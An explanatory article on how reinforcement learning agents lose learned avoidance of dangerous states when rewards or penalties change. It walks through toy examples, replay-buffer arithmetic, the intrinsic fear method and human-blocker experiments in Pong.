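# How reinforcement learning agents forget to avoid danger when penalties or rewards change during training

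## How avoidance is learned and what can erase it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. When some outcome must not happen, such as a robot arm hitting a person, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters a dangerous state or takes a dangerous action. After enough penalties, the agent learns to avoid those states and actions.

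This learned tendency, called avoidance behaviour, can later disappear. One cause is successful avoidance itself, because an agent that never goes near a danger stops collecting evidence that the danger exists. A change in the penalty or in the rest of the reward can also lead to this loss. Sometimes an agent instead keeps avoiding something long after its designers have removed the penalty.

### States, rewards and policies

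At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a driving agent, its position and speed, say), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The agent aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Reward and value can differ sharply. A step towards a cliff edge may bring no immediate penalty but still have a very low value, because a fall tends to follow.

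Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, divides the standard methods into two families. Value-based methods learn a value function and read the policy off it. The best known is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and after every step moves it a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

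Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, so that actions followed by better returns become more likely.

Methods also differ in the data they train on. On-policy methods train on experience that the current policy has just generated, and discard it after each round (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Off-policy methods can also use experience from other policies, including the agent's own earlier ones. They store experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. A full buffer usually discards the oldest experience first.

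### How success removes the evidence

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe the basic loop. Their concern is with catastrophes that a good policy would rarely or never visit, and with what they call danger states, from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. (Below, "dangerous state" covers both the catastrophe and its near neighbours.)

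Early in training, the agent enters dangerous states and receives penalties. Its value estimates for the dangerous actions fall, so the policy chooses them less often. This changes the state distribution, meaning how often each state occurs in the training data, and dangerous states become increasingly rare. Each later update fits the network to the states the agent still visits. If these updates also raise the estimates for the dangerous actions, the data contains no examples that would lower them again.

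How often the agent receives that corrective signal depends on how often it fails. A policy that steps off the cliff once in every 1,000 visits to the edge produces one corrective example per 1,000 visits, and a better policy produces fewer. Random exploration still produces a few, but designers commonly reduce exploration as training proceeds, and they have every reason to when a failure would be a real catastrophe. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as an extreme case of the general tension between taking in new information and keeping the old, because the learner's own policy keeps changing the data it learns from.

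### Tables and networks

Whether an estimate drifts depends on how the agent stores it. In tabular reinforcement learning, each state-action pair has its own table entry. Updating one entry does not change the others, so the estimate for a pair stays the same once the agent stops visiting it.

Tables suit only small problems. A robot with a camera will almost never see exactly the same image twice, so designers use function approximation, in which a neural network computes every value from one shared set of weights. Sharing weights lets the agent generalise, or act sensibly in a new state because it resembles others. It also means an update for one state changes the estimates for many more.

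A toy case, small enough to work by hand, shows what this can do. An agent can advance or retreat. Retreating is always worth 0. Two weights give the value of advancing:

value of advance = w1 + x·w2

where x is 0 in a safe state and 0.5 at a cliff edge. Suppose training supplies a target of 1 for advancing in the safe state and −10 for advancing at the edge. The weights that fit both are w1 = 1 and w2 = −22, since 1 + 0.5 × (−22) = −10. So the agent advances where it is safe and retreats at the edge.

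The agent now stays away from the edge, and the target in the safe state rises from 1 to 12. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The input to w2 in the safe state is 0, so w2 stays the same and the whole correction goes into w1, which rises to 12. The value of advancing at the edge becomes 12 − 11 = +1. This is higher than the 0 for retreating, so the agent goes over the edge the next time it gets there, even though neither the penalty nor the cliff has changed. A table would still hold −10 for the edge, but it would also hold −10 if the designers had since removed the penalty, which is a different fault.

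This loss does not show in the agent's behavior. While w1 climbs from 1 to 11, the estimate for the edge rises from −10 to 0, but the agent still retreats every time and the crash count stays at zero. Sanati and colleagues argue more generally that a learner can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance, so they want to measure forgetting separately from task scores.

One fall does not repair the damage either. With a step size of 0.1, the first fall lowers w1 from 12 to 10.9 and w2 from −22 to −22.55. This puts the estimate for the edge at about −0.4, and the agent retreats again. But the fall also lowers the estimate for the safe state, where the target is still 12. Ordinary training in the safe state restores w1 to 12, which raises the edge estimate to about +0.7, and the agent falls again. If the safe estimate recovers fully after each fall, it takes four falls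 before the edge estimate stays below zero, and then only by 0.06. The model could have represented both values all along, since w1 = 12 and w2 = −44 fit them exactly, but it lacked the data to learn them.

How much learning about one state changes the estimate for the other depends on how much their inputs overlap. Marochko, Johard and colleagues (2017), in *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents with neural network function approximation*, note that in a linear network the damage to old learning depends on the dot product between old and new inputs. In the toy case, the inputs are (1, 0) for the safe state and (1, 0.5) for the edge. Their dot product is 1, so every unit added to the safe estimate also adds a unit to the edge estimate. A table is the special case in which the dot product is zero for any two different entries. The theory is less simple for networks with several layers, but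 Marochko and colleagues report a similar tendency, with forgetting worst where information is widely distributed and overlaps heavily.

Spillover can also run the other way, from dangerous states to safe ones. Marochko and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of −1 for each failure, and it often did worse than if it had let the pole fall. They suspect that the many failures taught it to treat good states as risky because they resembled bad ones, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. The same effect occurs in the toy case when a fall at the edge lowers the value of the safe state.

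In the toy case, a heavier penalty gives the agent a margin of safety. With a target of −100 at the edge, w2 becomes −202, and the safe target would have to pass 101 before the agent advanced. But the estimate can still drift across that margin. Lipton and colleagues argue that this is why large negative rewards fail for ordinary deep Q-networks (neural networks trained by Q-learning): once the crashes have left the buffer, the updated values no longer discourage the agent from returning to danger.

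The safe target in the example could have risen without any change to the reward. In Q-learning, the target includes the agent's own estimate of future reward, so as the agent gets better at the later stages of a task, the targets for its earlier, safe states rise. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives such moving targets as one reason researchers expect interference between states to be bad even within a single task. The other reasons it lists are that successive observations are similar and that the policy keeps changing the mix of data.

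For example, *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) describes an agent that got stuck in one room of a video game, at a score of 6,660, however much longer it trained. A separate agent, set up so that learning elsewhere in the game could not interfere, got past that point whether it started from random weights or from a copy of the stuck agent's weights. A poor starting point therefore did not explain why the first agent got stuck.

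Tabular agents can also forget. An agent that moves to a new task may revisit the same entries under new rewards and overwrite them. Lipton and colleagues write that a tabular agent never forgets what it has learned about its environment, which is true of entries it no longer visits. Graham studied forgetting in tabular Q-learning on small graph-navigation tasks, training an agent on one task, then on a second, and testing it again on the first. Over a hundred trials, the amount of forgetting varied widely, and she found no statistically significant effect of task similarity by itself. Avoidance protects what a table stores about danger because it leaves the dangerous entries unvisited, and therefore unchanged.

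### An older discovery

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning in a neural network when later training changes weights that both depend on. Researchers knew about it well before deep reinforcement learning. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) credits two papers with drawing attention to it, one by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and one by Ratcliff soon after.

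McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 facts involving two. Within five learning trials on the new facts, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After ten trials it was 1%, and by 15 the network gave no correct answers. People learning successive lists of word pairs also forget the earlier list, but gradually.

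French reports that later researchers measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. Relearning was often very quick, which suggests that much of the old learning was still there, though in some cases more of it had been lost. Quick relearning makes forgetting addition facts less serious, but it helps much less when an agent has to avoid a catastrophe, because the agent relearns by experiencing another one.

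McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot old facts because the experimenters changed its training data, whereas a reinforcement learning agent changes its own training data when its behavior changes.

### What a replay buffer can hold

A replay buffer might prevent this forgetting, since it keeps old experience available for training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists preventing catastrophic forgetting as one of a buffer's main purposes, along with breaking up runs of near-identical data and using each step for more than one update. Its example is an agent that masters a hard level of a game and, without a buffer, would lose the skill during thousands of steps of failure on a later level.

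When disasters are rare, the agent seldom trains on them. Suppose an agent has become good enough to crash once per 100,000 steps, and its buffer holds a million steps. The buffer then contains about 10 crashes, and a randomly drawn batch of 32 examples includes one about once in 3,100 batches. In between, the network trains on roughly 100,000 examples without a crash, each of which can shift the shared weights. If the agent stops crashing altogether, the last crash leaves the buffer a million steps later and the corrective signal falls to zero. An unlimited buffer would keep the crashes, but their share of the data would keep shrinking. Ten crashes among 100 million steps are one example in ten million. Lipton and colleagues don't give these numbers, but they also conclude that states the policy no longer visits come to make up a vanishing share of the data, whether training draws on fresh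 experience, a recent window or the whole past.

Nolle and colleagues measured how long a buffer delays forgetting. They trained agents to park a simulated car in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. The spaces were first perpendicular, then angled at 25°, then at 50°, and finally parallel. The reward formula, including a penalty for collisions, stayed the same throughout.

An agent trained with PPO, a widely used on-policy method, lost most of its ability at perpendicular parking as soon as training moved to the second layout. So did an agent trained with Drama, which practises inside a learned simulation of the environment. An agent trained with SAC, an off-policy method with a buffer of a million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when its performance began to decline. By then the buffer had discarded half of its perpendicular-parking data, but the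 rest still made up about 25% of its contents. Crashes make up a far smaller share of the data in the calculation above, at 0.001%.

The experiment does not isolate avoidance, because the agents have to retain a whole parking skill rather than one fact about a cliff, and the success rate does not distinguish collisions from running out of time. It also compares whole algorithms, averaged over three to five runs, which differ in more than the buffer. A further test, in which Nolle and colleagues picked one of the four layouts at random for each episode, gives stronger evidence for the role of the data. All three kinds of agent did about as well on each layout as agents trained on that layout alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four and forgot because of the order of the data. The buffer delayed and slowed the forgetting but did not prevent it.

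### Four ways the reward can change

The drift described so far needs no change in the reward, but a change can hasten it, and different changes do different things. It helps to write the reward as

reward = task reward − penalty weight × violation

where the violation is 1 when the agent enters the dangerous state and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight sets how much safety counts against everything else. At the cliff edge in the toy case, suppose that advancing earns 2 for a short cut and that the penalty weight is 12, which gives the −10 used above.

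If the designers remove the penalty, advancing at the edge becomes worth +2. But an agent that never advances there never learns this, so its avoidance can persist.

The penalty weight may follow a schedule fixed in advance, rising or falling as training proceeds regardless of how the agent behaves. At a weight of 6, advancing at the edge is worth −4, so avoidance is still the better choice. Below a weight of 2, it no longer is.

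The training algorithm may change the penalty weight in response to the agent's behaviour. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers raise the weight when violations exceed a limit and lower it when they fall below, so the penalty shrinks once it has trained the agent to keep violations under the limit.

The penalty may also stay the same while the rest of the reward changes, either because the agent has a new task or because the old task now earns a larger reward. This happened when the reward for the safe target rose from 1 to 12. Such a change is easy to overlook because a designer who checks the penalty will find it intact.

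Each record in a replay buffer includes the reward that the agent received at the time, so after a penalty or reward changes, the agent keeps training on the old values until those records age out or someone rescores them. Training on old crashes teaches the agent a penalty that is too small if the designers have raised it, or one that no longer applies if they have removed it.

### Forgetting and rational unlearning

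Forgetting is the loss of avoidance that would still be worthwhile under the current reward. An agent can also stop avoiding something because a change in the reward means avoidance is no longer worthwhile, which is rational unlearning. For example, if the penalty weight drops from 12 to 1, going over the edge is worth +1, and an agent that starts doing so has responded correctly to the new reward.

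Sanati and colleagues draw a similar distinction for learning systems in general, arguing that a measure of forgetting must not count justified changes of belief. They test for forgetting by updating a learner on data generated from its own predictions. Such data contains nothing new to the learner, so if its predictions shift on average, the update has destroyed information. They prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which revises its beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, passes this test even as its parameters change. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of small corrective steps, fail it to some degree in every setting the researchers tried. Learning something new therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, although it does seem to when networks are trained by gradient descent.

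A more direct check for avoidance is to put the agent at the edge, in simulation if the danger is real, make it advance in one run and retreat in another, and compare the returns under the current reward. The toy case shows why this check is needed. After the safe target rose to 12, the network valued advancing at the edge at +1, although the true value was still −10. If the task reward had instead risen by 11 both at the edge and in the safe state, advancing at the edge would have earned 13 for the short cut minus 12 for the violation, and the true value would have been +1. The weights (w1 = 12 and w2 = −22) and the behaviour would be the same in both cases, so no inspection of the agent could tell them apart.

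The remedy depends on whether the agent forgot the danger or rationally unlearned to avoid it. More data about the danger, or some protection for what the agent learned earlier, can help against forgetting. These remedies don't address rational unlearning, because accurate data would only confirm that the dangerous action yields more reward. Unlearning is "rational" here only relative to the reward as written. If a robot starts knocking over vases because its designers set the penalty weight too low, it has learned correctly from that reward, and the designers need to raise the weight.

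Many real cases will fall between these two. Cutting the penalty weight from 12 to 6 leaves avoidance worthwhile but shrinks its margin from 10 to 4. An upward drift of 5, which was harmless before the cut, is then enough to make the agent choose the dangerous action.

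## A hill with a cliff: deep Q-networks and the intrinsic fear method

A trained network can forget to avoid danger even on a task hardly more complicated than the two-weight example. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) invented such a task, Adventure Seeker, and proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear. Their 2018 revision added a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by using the remedy.

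### A player on a hill

In Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to the position, so the reward increases uphill. The player falls off and the episode ends if the position goes above 1 or below 0. There is no separate penalty for falling, but the player loses all the reward that would have come afterwards.

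Falling forfeits a lot of reward. A player who starts at 0.5 and always moves right falls after about 50 turns, having collected about 37. A player who climbs to 0.9 and stays near there has collected nearly as much by then, and continues to collect about 0.9 a turn. The solution is to move left above a single threshold and right below it.

A deep Q-network with one hidden layer of 128 units finds a good policy quickly, but as training continues it collapses to moving right in every state, and the player walks off the cliff. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward. Higher is better almost everywhere on the hill, except in the last few hundredths. Once the player turns back before the edge, the network trains almost entirely on examples that fit the upward slope, and a smooth function fitted to those examples will tend to keep rising past the edge. The change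 can also be abrupt. Sanati and colleagues cite work on "policy churn", in which a value-based learner's preferred action changed across a large part of the input space after just a few updates.

Cart-Pole, the standard pole-balancing task, has a similar problem. The agent earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. It can fail in four ways, since either the pole or the cart can go too far left or right. A perfect policy never fails, but the deep Q-network that Lipton and colleagues trained settled into a constant rate of failures per step.

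*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) describes the same instability in other standard agents, none of which kept a consistently good Cart-Pole policy. An agent whose weights imitated biological synapses, with slower-changing hidden variables that preserved older values, played perfectly in most cases. The paper proposes that good play keeps the pole upright, so the agent overwrites what it knew about tilted poles. Because the agents differed mainly in how their weights retained older values, this comparison is better evidence of forgetting than a steady failure rate, which could have other causes.

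In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023), the performance of a deep Q-network with a replay buffer dropped sharply at around 4 million steps. The proposed explanation is that the buffer, which held 1 million steps, had discarded the early failures, so the network began to overestimate every action. This is plausible, but the run did not test it, and the buffer had already replaced its entire contents three times by then.

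### The intrinsic fear algorithm

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, which scores how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The method needs a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, but the designer does not have to list the dangerous states in advance. The fear model has the same architecture as the Q-network except for its output, which is a single score between 0 and 1.

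Training then goes like this:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores each step in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm adds the states just before it to a danger list, going back as many steps as the fear radius. It adds the earlier states of that episode to a safe list. If the episode was shorter than the radius, every state goes on the danger list.
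3. After every step, the Q-network trains on a random batch from the replay buffer, with a penalty for fear subtracted from its targets.
4. The fear model also trains after every step. Half of its batch comes from the danger list, with the label 1, and half from the safe list, with the label 0.

The penalty in step 3 changes the target for an action that leads to state s′:

target = usual Q-learning target − fear factor × fear score of s′

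The fear factor sets how much predicted danger counts against reward. If a step ends the episode, there is no future value to add, and the target is the immediate reward minus the whole fear factor. Lipton and colleagues used a fear factor of 40 in Adventure Seeker. Moving into a state with a fear score of 0.9 therefore lowers the target by 36, as much as the player would earn in 36 turns at the top of the hill.

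Lipton and colleagues increased the fear factor linearly from 0 to full strength over a set number of training steps, which they found made training more stable. A likely reason is that the fear model has few examples at first, so its early scores are close to arbitrary.

A changing penalty weight would normally leave outdated rewards in the replay buffer. Intrinsic fear avoids this by calculating the penalty from the latest fear scores each time it draws an example for training. Old experience therefore gets the current penalty, even experience from before the fear model had learned anything.

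### Why the danger list lasts

The replay buffer eventually discards old crashes, but the algorithm never removes a state from the danger list. More safe experience doesn't reduce the list's share of the fear model's training, because half of every batch comes from the list. In the earlier example, a million-step buffer contained ten crashes. With a fear radius of 5, those crashes put 50 states on the danger list. At every step, the fear model trains on a batch of 32 that includes 16 examples from that list, even if the agent never crashes again. The Q-network, which samples from the replay buffer, trained on one of the crashes only about once in 3,100 batches.

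The fear model also has its own weights, so updates to the Q-network cannot overwrite them. The Q-network can still forget, because its estimates for the edge may drift upward as before if the agent stays far from the cliff for long enough. But when the agent returns, every step inside the danger zone now carries a penalty, whether or not the agent falls, so a near miss provides the corrective signal that previously required a fall.

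Intrinsic fear protects the Q-network only if the penalty begins while the agent can still turn round and the fear model does not itself suffer catastrophic forgetting. Lipton and colleagues state the second condition explicitly. Always drawing half of the fear model's training examples from danger states makes such forgetting less likely but does not rule it out.

### Results on the hill, the pole and three Atari games

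For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5, since a player can escape with only a few steps' notice, and raised the fear factor to full strength by step 1,000. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs, while the ordinary deep Q-network kept falling. Once the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying, their episodes had no natural end, so Lipton and colleagues could not plot their reward per episode.

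On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius, and the results varied widely. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others failed repeatedly. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero score on exactly the 5 moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. On the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure and helped the agent avoid failure. Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20 to give earlier warning, and phased in the fear factor over a million steps. The agents with intrinsic fear then far outperformed otherwise identical agents without it.

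They also tested the agents on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three games, but only some of this is relevant to forgetting.

In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when the chicken reaches the other side. The ordinary agent, exploring at random, never scored in the few thousand episodes allowed, while the fearful agent learned to cross. Fear clearly helped by giving the agent feedback about cars before it had scored any points, but it didn't prevent forgetting here, because the ordinary agent had never learned to cross. In Asteroids, where the agent shoots rocks and must not hit them, the fearful agent also did much better than the ordinary one.

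In Seaquest, the agent steers underwater, shoots fish for points and must surface for oxygen. The fearful agent scored significantly more than the ordinary one but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing that earned enough points to make up for the extra deaths. For example, with a fear factor of 0.5, five steps of certain danger would subtract 2.5 in total. If each fish were worth 1, three extra fish would more than offset that penalty, although a death also loses the agent whatever it would have scored later. If so, the agent was responding correctly to a penalty that was too small rather than forgetting the danger, and a better memory of past deaths would not have prevented new ones.

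### Why not just replay the catastrophes more often?

Lipton and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy on the toy tasks, which left the reward unchanged and sampled catastrophes from the replay buffer more often. It did not improve on the ordinary deep Q-network, and they concluded that the notion of a danger zone seemed necessary.

Extra crash examples might not be enough, because each one corrects the estimate for the final action. In Cart-Pole that action no longer matters, and the choice that does came perhaps 20 steps earlier. Q-learning has to pass the correction back through all the states in between, and the agent has few recent examples of those. Intrinsic fear penalizes all the states leading up to the crash at once.

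Still, Lipton and colleagues report this result in only one sentence, without figures, and their comparison does not isolate the effect of the danger zone. Intrinsic fear also adds a penalty that the ordinary agent lacks, and it keeps its predictions in a separate network. Either could account for part of the difference. A fair test would give the ordinary agent an equally large penalty for the states before each crash, without the fear model.

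Too many deaths in the buffer may even do harm. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), a deep Q-network won only 10.6% of its attempts at the game's opening level after 10,000 episodes, and its performance repeatedly peaked and collapsed. The agent earned 0.5 for each step in the right direction and lost 50 for each death. The suggested cause is that deaths took up too much of the 50,000-step buffer, leaving too few examples of success. Adding a reward of 3 for hitting question blocks raised the win rate to 93.4%. The improvement fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the change also gave the agent more frequent rewards to learn from. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), restarting episodes from where earlier crashes began made another agent more cautious without raising its average reward.

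### How much reward can fear cost?

Intrinsic fear changes the agent's objective, so it could make a good policy score poorly. In their original version, Lipton and colleagues showed that it leaves the best policy unchanged under ideal conditions, where that policy never enters the danger zone and the fear model gives a score of exactly 0 everywhere outside it. The best policy then receives no penalty, and the penalty can only lower the returns of policies that enter the zone.

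The 2018 version allows the best policy to enter the danger zone occasionally. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward per step is at most:

fear factor × probability that the best policy is in the danger zone

For the proof, suppose the best policy spends 1% of its steps in the zone. The fear score never exceeds 1, so fear lowers this policy's average reward by at most 0.01 times the fear factor. A policy that is optimal with fear included must have at least this lowered average, and removing its own penalties can only raise its reward. Its true average reward is therefore at most 0.01 times the fear factor below the best policy's.

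With a fear factor of 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With a factor of 40, it is at most 0.4, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in the zone, the limit at a factor of 40 reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, since no policy could lose more than that.

The actual loss may be far smaller than the limit. In Adventure Seeker, five steps cover about 0.05, so the danger zone begins at around 0.95. If the best policy stayed near that point and spent half its time in the zone, the formula would give a useless limit of 20. But an agent with intrinsic fear could retreat to 0.90 and lose only 0.05 a turn, because the hill slopes gently and there is plenty of safe ground nearby.

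Other tasks have no such safe ground. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber, which earns more reward for a closer shave and so has a reason to press the blade harder and at a steeper angle. A good barber is always within a few steps of a cut, so the best policy is almost always in the danger zone and the limit is close to the whole fear factor. If the factor is large enough to matter, the safest response may be not to shave the customer at all. The example illustrates well why reward can lead an agent towards catastrophe, but it breaks the assumption that the best policy stays away from danger.

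Even when the assumptions hold, the formula limits lost reward but not the number of deaths. It also applies only if training finds the best policy for the modified reward. Deep Q-networks fail to find the best policy for the original reward on Adventure Seeker, which is why they need intrinsic fear.

The fear model can also be wrong. Lipton and colleagues' second theorem covers this case, with an error term that shrinks as the fear model trains on more examples. With high probability, the average error is at most

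3200 × (VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / N

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and the VC dimension measures how flexible the classifier is. For a VC dimension of 100 and 95% confidence, N has to reach about 330,000 before this limit drops below 1, which is the largest error a score between 0 and 1 can have. The theorem shows that more data helps in principle, but it offers little assurance to an agent that has learned from ten crashes.

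In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. The fear model learns from states that earlier policies visited, but its mistakes matter in the states that the new policy will visit. They add a term for the difference between those two state distributions, and expect the difference to shrink as learning settles down. It would grow again if the policy changed suddenly, as happens when a deep Q-network collapses to always moving right.

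If the fear model misses a danger, the agent may die there, and its death adds the missing examples to the danger list. But if the model raises a false alarm, the agent stays away and collects little evidence that the place is safe. Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states makes false alarms more likely. Suppose only 1% of states in ordinary play lead to catastrophe soon afterwards. A state equally typical of the danger and safe lists gets a score of 0.5, although the actual risk there is about 1%. With a fear factor of 40, the penalty is 20 instead of 0.4.

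### Too little fear and too much

Lipton and colleagues compare intrinsic fear to a parent scolding a child who runs around with a knife, because the child can learn without stabbing anyone. Their agents, however, still have to experience some catastrophes before the fear model can learn. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, removed that requirement by teaching the fear first.

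They used a simulated sidewalk where stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty. Before the agent began learning, they trained a memory network on 38 short sequences that approached the street and 38 that did not. The agent then learned with PPO and received a negative reward whenever the resemblance between its last few observations and the dangerous sequences passed a threshold. A weak resemblance was enough at a threshold of 0.25, while 0.95 required a near-certain match.

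Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues repeated the test with 26 dangerous examples in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The table gives the average number of steps per episode in both experiments, each with five runs per setting. The 2025 figures cover all 1,000 training episodes, while the 2026 figures cover only the last 200, for agents trained on the fear signal alone.

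| Fear setting | Sanchez and colleagues, 2025 | Sanchez and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 117 |
| Earlier fear method with no threshold | 61 | 44 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 131 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 140 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 100 |

The method with no threshold did worst because it punished the agent a little on every step. Dying carried no penalty, so the agent could reduce its total punishment by ending the episode early. Intrinsic fear is less prone to this problem because the agent receives the full fear factor as a penalty when it dies. But an agent that takes this penalty once might still do better than one that survives for a long time with false alarms. Three steps at a score of 0.5 already add up to a larger penalty than one death, not counting the reward the agent earns by surviving.

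The other settings suggest a trade-off, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Sanchez and colleagues interpret the low threshold as excessive fear, which keeps the agent safe but stops it from exploring, and the high threshold as too little fear, which lets it take more risks and find the goal more often. They expected the low threshold to produce the longest episodes, but the middle one did. They attribute this to low-threshold agents reaching the goal more often, which ends an episode early. But the average reward from the environment was only about 0.001, so successes were too rare to shorten the average episode by even one step. The difference between the low and middle settings was also smaller than the variation between runs. Fear helped these agents survive, but they still did not reach the goal reliably.

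In the later experiment, the high threshold failed altogether in one or two of the five runs. Sanchez and colleagues now suggest that a low threshold activates fear too seldom and that a high one activates it on almost every observation early in training. This seems to conflict with their own formula, in which any match that passes a threshold of 0.95 also passes 0.25. The agents with the high threshold did accumulate larger penalties, but a simpler explanation is that they were deterred less and so spent more time near the street.

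The same 2026 experiments include a car-racing game in which teaching agents where to drive worked better than teaching them what to avoid. The agent has to stay on the track, and touching the grass ends the episode. Agents taught to fear driving off the road lasted 18 to 25 steps on average, compared with 33 for agents with no fear. Agents taught to prefer the middle of the lane lasted 81 to 88 steps on average, although they collected less reward from the track because they drove more conservatively.

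Sanchez and colleagues freeze the fear memory while the agent trains, so later learning can neither erode nor correct it. They acknowledge that the fear persists even if the environment contradicts it, and rely on reward from the environment to eventually outweigh it.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, let the tolerance for fear vary instead. Their system predicts the safety cost of a driving action over the next few steps, adds a measure of its own uncertainty, and subtracts the result from the value target, much as Lipton and colleagues do. When predicted fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes control, and the agent later learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls when the system's predictions have been inaccurate and rises as the surroundings become familiar. The agent therefore has more freedom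 to practise near hazards it has learned to predict, provided that a competent driver is available to take over.

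## Pong with a forbidden zone: testing whether continued learning causes the relapses

Lipton and colleagues inferred forgetting mainly from their networks' repeated failures. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested for it more directly. They took an agent that had mastered a game, switched off its learning, and counted how often it still attempted a forbidden action.

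Their main aim was to train an agent without a single catastrophe, even at the start. Trial and error alone cannot do this, so they put a person between the agent and the game.

### A person, then a classifier

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Saunders and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe whenever the agent's paddle went close to the bottom of the screen. The ordinary game doesn't penalize this, and an agent without oversight did it more than 10,000 times. The agent can easily avoid the forbidden zone at the last moment, because a paddle just above it can still move up.

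For about the first four hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose an action that would take the paddle into the zone, the researcher substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The system recorded each frame, the agent's chosen action, and whether the researcher blocked it. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some harmless actions in order to avoid letting dangerous ones through. The blocker replaced the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at normal speed. The agent learned to play well and never entered the zone.

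A comparison agent also began with a person blocking it from the forbidden zone. After that, it could enter freely but was still penalized each time. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best return that agents achieved without oversight, so no gain in the game could make up for entering. Avoidance was therefore worthwhile throughout, which rules out rational unlearning. The agent's catastrophe rate fell to a low level but did not appear to be approaching zero.

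A similar comparison agent in Space Invaders, which was penalized for shooting its own defensive barriers, also kept causing catastrophes. But its training method clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh all the other rewards the agent might earn. Some of those catastrophes may have increased its total reward, which makes Pong the clearer test.

### Turning learning off

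The Pong agent used A3C, a policy-gradient method in which a network gives each action a probability and the agent picks at random according to those probabilities. The relapses could therefore have happened by chance, because an agent that gives the forbidden action a tiny but fixed probability will occasionally pick it without having forgotten anything.

To check this, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent tried to enter the zone, to estimate how often it would have entered without the blocker. It tried about once per 100,000 frames, or once per 100 episodes. They then measured the rate with learning on and with the learning rate set to zero. In each case, they tested the agent both when it sampled its actions from its policy and when it always took the most probable action. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

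| | Random choice | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Learning off | 0.003 (0.001) | 0 (0) |

Random action choice accounts for only a small part of the relapses. The agent that chose actions at random made about one attempt every 80 episodes while it was still learning, and about one every 330 once its weights were fixed. Removing the randomness while learning continued made attempts more frequent, at about one every 13 episodes. The attempts stopped only when both learning and randomness were off.

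The right-hand column is the stronger evidence because a rate of 0.079 is more than four standard errors above zero, while the difference between 0.012 and 0.003 is only about two standard errors.

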